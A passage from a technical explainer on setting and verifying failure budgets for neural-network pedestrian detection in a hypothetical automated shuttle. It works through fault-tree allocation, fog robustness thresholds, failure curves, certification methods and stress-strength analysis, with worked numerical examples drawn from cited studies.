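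To check the model, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adjusted it to a real automated driving system, whose neural network detects objects by lidar. They then ran that system in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 missed images in a row would be safe. They suppressed detections in 23 to 27 images in a row at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missed images, 17 per cent did with 24, and all did with 27. The model was cautious mainly because it assumed that the vehicle would accelerate fully whenever braking stopped, which the real software didn't do.

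They conclude that it's enough to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within the 56 images of that approach. The model's own limit would be safer, because a hundred runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 3 per cent, and the test covered only one scenario.

ISO 21448 calls for engineers to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this often impossible and unnecessary for showing safety. A network may miss a car because of a background pattern that nobody can describe. They would instead divide the driving conditions into classes, measure how often the dangerous sequence occurs in each class, and add up the results, each weighted by how common the class is. This works for the shuttle even if nobody knows why fog makes the network fail. But engineers still have to choose the classes, and a "poor weather" class that mixed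 light mist with dense fog would hide how often the sequence occurs in dense fog.

The method also needs the network to produce output that people can understand, such as a list of objects. It doesn't work for a vehicle that relies mainly on a chain of neural networks passing internal numbers from one to the next. The shuttle meets this requirement because its network marks people in the image.

### Where a numerical target can come from

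The numerical targets in ISO 26262 are for hardware. For ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The figure for ASIL C is 10⁻⁷, and the standard recommends the same for ASIL B. A network's miss in fog isn't a random hardware failure, so these targets don't apply to it. Dividing the hardware figure by the number of demands per hour would also be a mistake, because the ASIL already reflects how often the vehicle is in the dangerous situation and the division would count this twice.

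Civil aviation has a similar gap. Its safety rules limit the probability of a failure according to how serious its effects are, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor effects. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers have so far allocated these limits only to hardware. For software, they prescribe a development process with varying levels of rigor.

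Another starting point for the failure budget is the accident rate of human drivers. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a figure of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. A vehicle has many hazards, so each can be allotted only a fraction of that rate.

Britain's draft safety principles of 2026 describe how an automated vehicle should behave on the road and set no numerical targets. A manufacturer could still offer a failure probability as evidence, but would have to justify its own target.

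### A budget for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer sets a target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hitting a pedestrian because the shuttle failed to brake. This is a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The fault tree uses probabilities per demand, so the manufacturer also needs to know the number of demands per hour.

An earlier example assumed two demands an hour, counting everyone who steps in front of the shuttle. Most of these people would be out of the way before it arrived. The target concerns collisions, so we count only the demands on which the shuttle would hit the person if it didn't brake. If these make up one in 200 of the original demands, the rate is 0.01 per hour, or one every hundred hours.

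| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed for the top event, per demand | 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Half of this for "neither channel reports the pedestrian" | 0.00001 / 2 | 0.000005 |
| Each channel, if both get the same | √0.000005 | 0.0022 |
| The network, after subtracting the broken camera | 0.0022 − 0.0001 | 0.0021 |

The square root is correct only if the channels fail independently. A common cause such as heavy rain would make each channel's failure budget much smaller.

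The shuttle's top event has a probability of 0.000212 per demand, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 21 times the target. Keeping the shuttle in the depot during dense fog would lower the network's failure probability to 0.002, just inside its budget, but the radar channel's failure probability of 0.02 would still be nine times its budget.

The camera and radar channels don't need equal failure probabilities, because only the product of the two matters. If the radar can't be improved, the whole camera channel can fail on at most 0.00025 of demands. A broken camera accounts for 0.0001 of this, which leaves 0.00015 for the network. If the network's failure probability stays at 0.01, the radar's has to fall to about 0.0005. The manufacturer should choose whichever improvement is cheaper.

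The other half of the target has to cover everything without a backup. In the original table, the brakes alone fail on 0.00001 of demands, which would use up the entire target, so they have to improve as well. The software that decides when to brake needs a share too. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also reserve part of the total for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of.

The demand rate matters as much as any failure probability, and it is easy to get wrong. If there were two critical demands an hour instead of 0.01, the allowed failure probability per demand would be 200 times smaller. Each channel's budget would fall only 14-fold, from 0.0022 to 0.00016, because the reduction is split between the two channels. No test of the network would reveal an error in the demand rate.

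### From images to demands

Developers usually measure how often a network misses a person in a single image, while the budget is for a whole demand. Suppose the shuttle takes ten images a second and has half a second to notice a pedestrian. It then has five images, and the network fails if it misses the person in all of them. With a miss rate of 0.01 per image, the answer depends on how the misses are related:

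- If they are independent, the probability is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.
- If a person missed once is always missed again, it is 0.01.

The budget of 0.0021 lies between these values, so the miss rate per image isn't enough to show whether the network meets it. Engineers also have to measure persistence, which a simple model represents as the probability c that the network misses the person again after a miss. Five misses in a row then have probability 0.01 × c⁴, which stays within the budget if c is at most about 0.68. In dense fog, the shuttle's network has a c of 1. Since 0.8 per cent of demands fall in such fog, taking more images cannot bring its failure probability below 0.008.

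The same problem affects the MoSAFE example, where a single patch of fog that hides the obstacle for two seconds is enough to cause the whole sequence of misses. If the network missed each image independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the probability of 19 or more misses among 150 would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so assuming independence would make the car look practically perfect.

Pai works in the opposite direction, from a fault-tree budget to a required miss rate per image. In his example, an aircraft has a camera and a neural network that detects "no entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew. An earlier safety assessment had set a limit of 0.0004 missed signs per flight. The aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit is 0.0002 misses per sign.

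The network gets 12 images of each sign. The software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, which means that the component fails with seven or more misses. If every image has the same miss probability p and the images are independent, the component fails with probability

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals the budget at p ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, for which the formula gives about 0.00005. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough for a budget of two failures in 10,000. To show in a test that the network stays below the limit, he calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images.

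Pai concedes that successive images from a taxiing aircraft are not independent. He defends assuming independence by arguing that the formula only sets requirements and that developers must test the finished component with real sequences. He also argues that a network that meets the requirements will meet the budget by construction, because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and the worst case.

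This last argument fails for a network like the shuttle's. Its miss rate is only 0.01 per image, a tenth of what Pai allows, but fog would make it miss all 12 images on 0.8 per cent of occasions, which is 40 times the budget. The miss rate per image is useful as a minimum requirement, because developers can check it early and retrain any network that fails. A pass is weak evidence that the network meets its budget until someone has tested whole sequences in the conditions that make misses persist.

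### Which failure rates matter most

A budget should be strictest where a failure most increases the accident rate. Popov and colleagues studied this with a stochastic model of a vehicle that moves at random between a few states. It starts in normal driving. When a hazard appears, the vehicle either perceives it correctly or overlooks it, and it may notice an overlooked hazard late. Each state can lead back to normal driving or to an accident. The hazard rate, about one every 18 seconds of normal driving, came from recordings of human drivers on German motorways. A hazard means a gap that could close within five seconds under pessimistic assumptions, so nearly all hazards pass harmlessly.

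The results are for 9,100 hours of driving, slightly more than a year without a break. If the vehicle overlooked one hazard in 10,000 and made no other errors, the probability of an accident was almost 2 per cent. If it overlooked five in 10,000, the probability was 8 per cent. How long a hazard stayed unnoticed made no visible difference, and false alarms made hardly any. Errors after a correct detection had a far larger effect. When the software meant to keep the vehicle safe failed on one correctly perceived hazard in a million, the probability of an accident rose above 80 per cent.

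Simple arithmetic explains most of this. The vehicle meets well over a million hazards in 9,100 hours, so an error in one response in a million causes one or two accidents on average. If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it misses between 100 and 200, but in the model each late detection has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an accident. That is a very lenient assumption. If the chance were 1 in 100, missed hazards would cause about as many accidents as faulty responses. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. The same is true for the shuttle, where every critical demand without braking is assumed to end in a collision.

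A later version, described in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes fast from slow driving and intersections from the roads between them. It counts an accident above 15 metres per second as serious. Missed hazards caused most serious accidents in fast driving between intersections. At low speed, where accidents were minor, misses at intersections did more harm. With one hazard in 1,000 overlooked everywhere, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.001. Reducing the miss rate tenfold also reduced this probability tenfold. A manufacturer could use such results to give the network a separate budget for each driving situation and put the most effort into the worst one.

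The driving policy, which decides how the vehicle responds to what it perceives, again had the largest influence. When Popov and colleagues varied several failure rates together, the ten experiments fell into two groups according to the policy's failure rate. In the group with the better policy, a tenfold change in the probability of overlooking a hazard made almost no difference. As in the first version, they had to assume many of the accident rates.

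For the shuttle, the lesson applies to the half of the target that isn't allocated to the channels. Radar can detect what the network misses, but no other component can compensate if the braking software fails to act on detections from either channel. Like the brakes, this software would be a minimal cut set on its own, and the two have to share a failure budget of 0.000005 per demand. The network's budget is more than 400 times as large because the radar channel can compensate for its misses.

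## Measuring a robustness threshold by testing

If both channels get the same budget, the shuttle's network may miss a pedestrian on at most 0.0021 of demands. Counting misses on the road would take years, because dense fog is rare and so are people who step in front of the shuttle. Engineers therefore measure how often the network fails at each density of fog:

1. Choose a threat and a physical scale for its intensity.
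2. Decide what counts as a failure.
3. Collect many scenes in which a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path, and show each scene to the network at rising intensity.
4. At each intensity t, divide the number of failed scenes by the number tested. Plotted against t, the results form the failure curve g(t).
5. Read off the robustness threshold r, the highest intensity up to which g(t) stays at or below an allowed rate a.

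For the shuttle, let the fog intensity be 1,000 divided by the visibility in metres. A visibility of 100 metres is then 10 units of fog, and 50 metres is 20 units. Suppose the tests give these results:

| Fog (units) | Visibility | Share of scenes in which the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 200 m | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 100 m | 0.001 |
| 12 | 83 m | 0.02 |
| 15 | 67 m | 0.4 |
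| 20 | 50 m | 1 |

With an allowed rate of 0.001, the threshold is 10 units. The curve fits the earlier figures if dense fog begins at 20 units. The miss rate of 0.002 outside dense fog is then an average that includes the steep part of the curve between 10 and 20 units.

The allowed rate has to be below the network's budget, because misses in thicker fog also use up part of that budget. A stricter allowed rate lowers the threshold or leaves the network without one. If the allowed rate a were 0.0005, this network would have no threshold, since its miss rate is higher than that in clear air.

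### What counts as a failure

Most published weather tests do not answer the question in step 2. A vehicle acts only on detections above a fixed confidence, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that researchers usually report average precision, a score that combines the results at all confidence settings. A network can have a good average precision and still miss too many people at the setting the shuttle uses.

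The timing matters as much as the setting. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge detections by whether they come before the vehicle's stopping distance, which they calculate in metres as

speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)

with the speed in kilometres per hour and the reaction time in seconds. For a shuttle at 20 kilometres per hour with a reaction time of one second, this gives 7.7 metres on dry asphalt (friction 0.75) and 12 metres on wet asphalt (friction 0.25). Roads are often wet in fog, so the shuttle's engineers should count a scene as failed if the network has not reported the pedestrian by 12 metres.

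Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They averaged the confidence of five detectors and required the average to reach at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and not to drop below that afterwards. In one run, in clear weather, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, and the average didn't pass 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres. In a score over all images of the approach, those late detections would have counted in the detectors' favour. In another run, on a rainy night, the average rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell back to 0.55 and reached 0.75 only at about 12.55 metres. An average over five detectors can't give the failure probability of any one of them, but the shuttle's engineers could apply the same test to a single network.

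### The critical intensity of a scene

The critical intensity of a scene is the lowest intensity at which the network fails in it. A pedestrian in a yellow coat might have a critical intensity of 19 units, and one in grey beside a grey wall 11 units. If failure persists, meaning that the network also fails at every higher intensity, it fails at t in exactly those scenes whose critical intensity C is t or less. So

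g(t) = P(C ≤ t)

and the failure curve is simply the cumulative distribution of the critical intensities. A rate of 0.001 at 10 units means that 10 scenes out of 10,000 have a critical intensity of 10 or less.

Persistence also lets engineers find a scene's critical intensity with few tests. They test the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that must contain the critical intensity, and so on. Six tests narrow a range of 20 units to about 0.3 units.

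*Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024), which builds on work by Bosman and colleagues, measures something similar for networks that read handwritten digits. An image's "critical epsilon" is the largest size up to which no change to its pixels alters the network's answer. Kielhöfer proposes the 5 per cent quantile of the critical epsilons across images as a measure of the whole network, which corresponds to an allowed rate of 0.05. Estimating this quantile took about 1,000 images. Assuming that the critical epsilons follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) cut this to about 30, but the estimate then agreed with the one from the larger sample only about 80 per cent of the time. The assumption would be riskier for a rate of 0.001, which depends on the extreme tail of the distribution.

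For Kielhöfer's measure, persistence holds by definition, because the set of all changes up to a given size includes all smaller ones. It need not hold for fog. When the sun is low, thin fog may produce a glare that thicker fog dims. Suppose the network fails in such a scene between 4 and 6 units, works at 8, and fails again from 12 onwards. A binary search between 0 and 16 starts at 8, where the network works, so it moves upwards and ends near 12 without testing the range from 4 to 6, where the glare causes a miss. If enough scenes behave like this, the engineers will report too high a threshold.

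Testing every level and recording the first failure instead overstates the failure rate, which is the safer error. The scene's critical intensity is now 4, so P(C ≤ 8) counts the scene as a failure even though the network works at 8 units. Counting failures separately at each level gives the correct curve in either case, but it needs more tests.

The problem is hard to see in published averages. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the performance of four detectors fell steadily as most kinds of image damage became more severe. An average can fall steadily even when a detector fails and then recovers in many scenes.

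### Where measured curves bend

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) contains one of the clearest measured curves, though not for a driving network. It covers five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One of them, Qwen-2B, had to choose between four answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25:

| Visibility in fog | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 |
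| 62.5 m | 0.97 |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 |
| 3.9 m | 0.25 |

The model's error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent by 62.5 metres, but on a graph its performance looks flat down to about 60 metres and then drops sharply. For an allowed rate of 0.001 there is no threshold, because the model exceeds that rate even in clear air. The threshold for a safety function lies in the part of the curve that looks flat, so engineers should plot the failure rate on a logarithmic scale.

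Other detectors lose most of their performance much earlier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of camera-based drone detection, found the steepest losses in light to moderate fog. The detection score fell from 0.492 at the lowest level of uniform fog to 0.114 at the highest. The detector located the drones it still found almost as accurately as before, but as the others faded, its confidence in them dropped below the cutoff for reporting a detection. Testing only in clear air and heavy fog would have shown the total loss but not the fog levels at which performance fell fastest.

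### Severity levels and real fog

Many robustness tests derive from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for comparing image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Software damages each photograph with noise, blur, artificial fog and other corruptions at severity levels from 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet.

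These levels have no physical unit, and a higher level does not always mean a larger change to the image, either within one type of degradation or between types. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes an image. For colour saturation, level 3 changes it less than level 2 by all three of their measures. For frost, level 4 changes it less than level 3 by two of the three. The mildest fog disturbs the structure of an image more than the strongest Gaussian noise (0.163 against 0.067, where higher is worse), although the noise changes the individual pixels more. Becker and colleagues stress that none of these measures predicts how hard an image is for a detector.

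A threshold of "severity 3" is therefore useless for a fault tree, since no weather station records how often severity 3 occurs. The fog densities of 33 and 67 per cent in the stop-sign experiments have the same drawback, because they are simulator settings. Results by type of weather can help a developer choose a detector, but they are even less useful for finding a threshold because they don't include the weather's intensity. For example, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained several detectors on clear days only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. DETR came last, with 0.6859 on their Weather Robustness Index.

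Visibility is a better scale. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving data, has fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, or 6, 10 and 20 of the shuttle's units. Its software calculates every pixel with Koschmieder's formula:

foggy pixel = w × clear pixel + (1 − w) × brightness of the fog, where w = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β describes how quickly the fog weakens light. At 10 units, β is 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian 12 metres away keeps 70 per cent of their contrast. At 20 units, the same pedestrian keeps 49 per cent.

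Visibility in metres also needs a definition. *FogDrive* uses the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5 per cent, so β = 3 / visibility. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) uses 2 per cent, so β = 3.912 / visibility. The same fog could therefore have a visibility of 100 metres by the first definition and 130 by the second, and the shuttle's threshold would be 10 units or 7.7 respectively. The laboratory that tests the network and the weather service that supplies the records have to use the same definition, or someone has to convert one set of figures to match the other.

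A single number also can't represent how the fog is distributed. The search-and-rescue project tested how well a drone recognised people in two kinds of simulated fog. With the colour camera, the success rate was 43 per cent in uniform fog with a visibility of 10 metres, and 11 per cent at 5 metres. In dense, patchy fog that hid the person beyond about 5 to 10 metres, it was 28 per cent. A threshold measured in uniform fog may therefore be too optimistic for a harbour where banks of fog drift across the road.

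### Sources of evidence

| Evidence | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real weather | The camera and the network | Dense fog is rare, and much else changes with it |
| Test chamber | The scene, with real fog at a set density | Few backgrounds, and dummies instead of people |
| Simulation | Everything the engineers do not vary on purpose | Artificial images |
| Digitally added fog | A real photograph | Everything except the fog stays as in clear weather |
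| Formal proof | One input and an exact set of changes to it | Fog is hard to express as such a set |

Images taken in real weather are the most convincing evidence but the hardest to get. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* mentions Foggy Driving, a collection of only 101 real photographs. Even a perfect result on 101 images would be almost no evidence that the failure rate is as low as 0.001. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds that real collections typically don't record the visibility, so nobody can place their images on the scale. That project instead added simulated fog with visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 metres to a well-known set of clear driving images.

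Adding fog to a photograph allows a direct comparison, since any change in the output must come from the fog. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes a robustness test as an intervention that makes a rare condition common while the rest of the scene stays the same. On a real route, however, other conditions change along with the fog, which often comes at dawn, when the light is poor, the road is wet and people wear dark coats. If the engineers add fog to photographs taken at noon, they measure g(t) for foggy noons. The fault tree needs g(t) for the demands on which fog actually occurs, so the photographs should come from the hours and seasons in which the route has fog.

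Simulation can also vary the light and the road, and can replay a whole approach instead of a single image. It works better for some sensors than for others. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data free of fog because a synthetic fog model would introduce an error that real radar does not have. A simulated test of both shuttle channels could therefore provide some evidence about the camera but little about the radar.

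A sensible order is to map the curve with simulated or added fog, where thousands of scenes are easy to test, and then check a few points near the threshold in a chamber or in real fog. Vassilev and colleagues did a small version of this with a real test vehicle. Its detectors also got worse in difficult conditions, as the simulation had suggested, but the agreement was only qualitative and would not justify a threshold of 10 units rather than 8.

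Formal proof uses a program to show mathematically, without sampling, that no input within a defined set can make the network fail. The proof applies only to that set and to the version of the network that the program analysed.

### Random disturbance and the worst case

Robustness proofs usually concern the worst case. For a classifier, Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, define the safety level of an output as the correct class's lead over its rival. The worst-case level is the lowest lead that any disturbance can produce. The probabilistic level is the highest lead that the output meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. A single bad disturbance, however unlikely, makes the network fail the worst-case test, but the network may still pass the probabilistic test if ε is above zero.

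Security engineers need the worst case because an attacker will look for it, while a fault tree needs a probability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that most assessment methods were developed for attacks, and that researchers usually assess robustness to natural disturbances with benchmarks.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, offer a method between the two. It limits the failure rate under random disturbances such as rotation, blur or a change of brightness. For one image, it works as follows:

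1. Draw a random disturbance from a stated range, such as a rotation of up to 35 degrees either way, and apply it to the image.
2. Check whether the network's answer is stable. PRoA counts it as stable only if no class's score has changed by as much as half the lead of the top class. This is stricter than necessary, so some harmless changes count as failures.
3. Calculate the share of stable answers so far, and a margin of error that shrinks with the number of draws n.
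4. Certify the image once the share minus the margin is at least 1 − τ, where τ is the tolerated failure rate. Reject it once the share plus the margin is below 1 − τ. Otherwise draw again.

The margin is

√[(0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ) / 1.8) / n]

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong estimate. Ordinary formulas require a fixed number of draws, but this one remains valid if the test stops as soon as the result is clear.

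Zhang and colleagues tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent. With δ = 0.0001, certifying an image takes at least about 3,800 draws. For a rate of 0.001 it would take about ten million, even if the network never failed. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses adaptive multi-level splitting, which needs less computation for rare failures. The method approaches the failure in stages and multiplies their probabilities, so three stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of 0.001.

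PRoA's results show how much the choice of measure matters. For an ordinarily trained network on small colour photographs, with rotations of up to 35 degrees:

| Measure | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Correct in a test with random rotations | 76.8% |
| Certified by PRoA to fail on fewer than 5% of rotations | 32.0% |
| Correct at every rotation in a systematic search | 26.9% |

For a larger network, ResNetV2-50, PRoA certified 57.8 per cent of images under rotation. (The paper's text describes these as the images that fail too often, but by its own definition they are the ones that pass.)

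Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to small random changes of all pixels. A network is ε-robust at an image if it gives the wrong answer for less than a share ε of all the changes within a given radius. For one small network, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the largest error-free radius that a proof tool could guarantee was usually less than 2. With one error in 1,000 allowed, the network was robust at a radius of 18.49 for 70 per cent of the images. Allowing errors explains only part of this gap, because the proof tool underestimates the true safe radius.

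Huang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest radius. They assume that failures increase with the radius, which they acknowledge nobody has proved. The averaging makes this assumption hard to notice. An image from their tests has 3,072 colour values, and in nearly every random sample at least one of them changes by more than 99 per cent of the radius, so a test with a large radius contains almost no mild disturbances.

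Neither method yields a failure curve directly, because each certifies single images. If a share q of the images is certified for a failure rate of ε, the failure rate over all images is at most

q × ε + (1 − q)

since the network might always fail on the rest. With PRoA's 32 per cent, this gives 0.32 × 0.05 + 0.68, or about 70 per cent, while the test with random rotations found errors on only 23 per cent of images. To show a rate of 0.001 in this way, engineers would have to certify more than 99.9 per cent of their scenes. It is simpler to draw a new scene and a new disturbance for every test and count the failures. The certificates are more useful for finding the scenes in which the network is weak.

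### A parking agent under lidar noise

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested a network that steers instead of detecting people. It had learned to park a simulated Audi by trial and error, and succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts. Its main input is 61 distance measurements from a lidar on the roof.

Bellotti and colleagues took three tight situations from successful attempts: a space between two cars, a car close behind, and two cars on the left. For each, they defined two dangerous outputs, such as accelerating hard while steering sharply left. They used Marabou, a program for proving properties of neural networks, to confirm that the agent produced none of these six outputs when its measurements were clean. They then added noise and ran 1,000 checks for each test. In the space between two cars,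 Gaussian noise made the agent accelerate hard while steering sharply left in 11 per cent of cases.

They describe the overall loss of safety as slight. If the allowed rate is 0.001, however, 11 per cent is 110 times the limit, and the threshold would lie at a lower noise level. That threshold would also apply to only three moments of parking. Although Marabou is a proof tool, the percentages come from sampling, and proofs over whole ranges of noisy input remain future work.

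In almost all the tests, dangerous outputs became more frequent as the disturbance grew, then rarer again. For the hard acceleration to the left, the turning point under Gaussian noise was 0.6, with measurements scaled from −1 to 1. In stronger noise the agent increasingly stood still, which it had not been trained to do. Standing still is usually safe in a car park, so the failure rate fell even though the agent probably perceived its surroundings no better. Testing only very strong noise would have missed the most dangerous range.

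Heavy sensor noise could similarly make the shuttle's network detect people everywhere, which would reduce its miss rate to zero but make the shuttle brake constantly. The engineers should therefore plot a second curve, for false detections, for use in the fault tree for needless braking.

### Fog in the dark

A threshold measured for fog alone is of little use for predicting the effect of fog combined with other conditions. Vassilev and colleagues varied cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction, giving 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). Fog and a low sun had the largest effect among the weather settings, and one of the detectors gave its most erratic results in dense fog and darkness combined. In some runs, the ambulance had a larger effect than the weather. In clear daylight, it delayed recognition of the sign to 13.55 metres. Clouds, rain, fog and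 darkness together delayed recognition only a little further, to 11 or 12 metres.

The shuttle's network might detect people in 10 units of fog by day and on a clear night, but miss them at night in 6 units of fog. The failure curve then becomes a surface g(t, s), where s is the darkness, and no single value of r describes it. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because using ten levels instead of three would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 400,000. Engineers can test fog under the worst lighting on the route and use that threshold throughout, which is safe but might keep the shuttle in the depot on many mornings when it could run safely. They can also use separate thresholds for day and night if the weather data distinguish the two.

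### Easy and hard scenes

The failure curve averages over scenes, so an average of 0.001 can conceal a group of people whom the network often misses. Suppose 1 per cent of the test scenes show a child half hidden by a parked car, and at 10 units the network misses one in ten of these children. If it misses no one else, the average is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the network passes.

For the fault tree, this average is correct as long as hidden children make up 1 per cent of the demands on the route. If a new school raises their share to 5 per cent, the failure rate at 10 units becomes 0.005 and the threshold no longer holds, although neither the network nor the fog has changed. If the test set has too many easy scenes, the measured failure rate is too low from the start. Adults in open streets are easier to photograph than children between cars, so developers are likely to have more images of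 the adults.

Engineers can guard against this by measuring separate curves for groups that are hard to detect, such as children, people in dark clothes and partly hidden people. The threshold for partly hidden children might be 4 units instead of 10, or might not exist. The manufacturer could then slow the shuttle beside parked cars, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network more time to detect a child.

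## Estimating how often conditions exceed the threshold

In fog of up to 10 units, the shuttle's network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how often people step into the shuttle's path in thicker fog. Engineers therefore have to combine the failure curve with weather data for the route to get a value for event N.

### A bound on the failure probability

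Let f(t) be the probability density of T, the fog intensity on a demand. The network's failure probability is the average of the failure curve, weighted by how often each intensity occurs:

P(N) = ∫ g(t) f(t) dt

Engineers who know the whole curve can calculate this directly. If they only know that g(t) stays at or below a up to the threshold r, they can split the integral at r:

- Up to r, the network fails on at most a share a of demands, so this part is at most a × P(T ≤ r).
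- Above r, the network might fail every time, so this part is at most P(T > r).

Together this gives

P(N) ≤ a × P(T ≤ r) + P(T > r)

A common shortcut is to enter the exceedance probability P(T > r) alone in the fault tree. This assumes that the network never fails up to r and always fails above it. The first assumption biases the result low, and the second biases it high.

In the original town centre, 0.8 per cent of demands fall in dense fog of 20 units or more. If another 0.4 per cent fall in fog between 10 and 20 units, the exceedance probability is 0.012 and the bound is 0.013. The true value of P(N) is 0.010, so the bound is close enough for the shortcut to be acceptable here.

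Now suppose the manufacturer sells the shuttle to a town on a lake, where fog is common but thin. The fog's intensity, T, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 unit, so P(T > t) = e^(−t). The exceedance probability is e^(−10), or 0.000045. With a = 0.001, the bound is 0.001 × 0.999955 + 0.000045 ≈ 0.00105, 23 times the exceedance probability. Joining the measured points of the failure curve with straight lines and integrating gives 0.00082.

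| Route | Shortcut | Bound | Integral over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original town centre | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Lake town | 0.000045 | 0.00105 | 0.00082 |

Almost all the misses in the lake town happen in clear air or thin fog, where the network misses eight to ten pedestrians in 10,000. Fog above the threshold adds only about 0.000001 to the overall probability of a miss, because it is rare and hardly ever much thicker than 10 units.

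An engineer who used the shortcut in the lake town would approve a shuttle that should be rejected. The manufacturer allows a probability of at most 0.000005 for "neither channel reports the pedestrian". The camera is broken on 0.0001 of demands, and the radar channel fails on 0.02. The shortcut puts the network's failure probability at 0.000045, which gives (0.0001 + 0.000045) × 0.02 = 0.0000029, within the limit. Replacing 0.000045 with 0.00082 gives 0.000018, almost four times the limit.

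The bound holds for any r, as long as a is the highest failure rate up to r, so engineers can try several pairs. In the lake town, a threshold of 5 units with a = 0.0009 gives 0.0076, because fog exceeds 5 units on 0.7 per cent of demands. A threshold of 12 units with a = 0.02 gives 0.02, so 10 units is a good choice. Engineers can also use all the measured points by multiplying the probability of each band of fog by the failure rate at its upper end and adding the products. This gives 0.00090, which is closer to the integral, but it is valid only if the failure rate never falls as the fog thickens.

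### Stress and strength

Reliability engineers know this calculation as stress-strength analysis. A beam breaks when the load on it exceeds its strength, and both vary from case to case. For the network, the stress is the fog intensity T. The strength is the scene's critical intensity C. If failure persists at higher intensities and C and T are independent, then

P(N) = P(C ≤ T) = ∫ P(C ≤ t) f(t) dt

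This is the same integral as before, because P(C ≤ t) is the failure curve g(t). The robustness threshold is a single point in the distribution of C. It is the intensity below which the network fails in only a share a of the scenes.

If T and C both follow normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ, their difference is also normal and the integral has a simple solution:

P(N) = Φ((μ_T − μ_C) / √(σ_T² + σ_C²))

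A normal distribution is a poor model of fog, because fog density can't be negative and is occasionally very high. It is a more plausible model of the electronic noise in the camera. Suppose the noise has a mean of 4 units and a standard deviation of 1, and the critical noise level has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The network then fails with probability Φ(−3.33), or about 0.0004. An engineer who treated the critical level as a fixed 10 units would get Φ(−6), or about one in a billion.

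The bound, by contrast, overestimates the failure probability. For a = 0.001, the threshold is 5.4 units, and the noise exceeds this on 8.6 per cent of demands. The bound is therefore 0.087, about 200 times the true value, because it counts a failure whenever the noise is high enough to make the network fail in the hardest scenes. A high bound may mean that the network is unsafe or only that scenes differ widely in difficulty, and testing with noise above the threshold shows which is the case.

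The failure probability also depends on whether T and C are independent. Poor light, for example, increases camera noise and makes people harder to see. If T and C have a correlation ρ, the expression under the root becomes σ_T² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Tσ_C. A correlation of −0.5 raises the failure probability from 0.0004 to 0.003.

### Weather records, mission profiles and fleet logs

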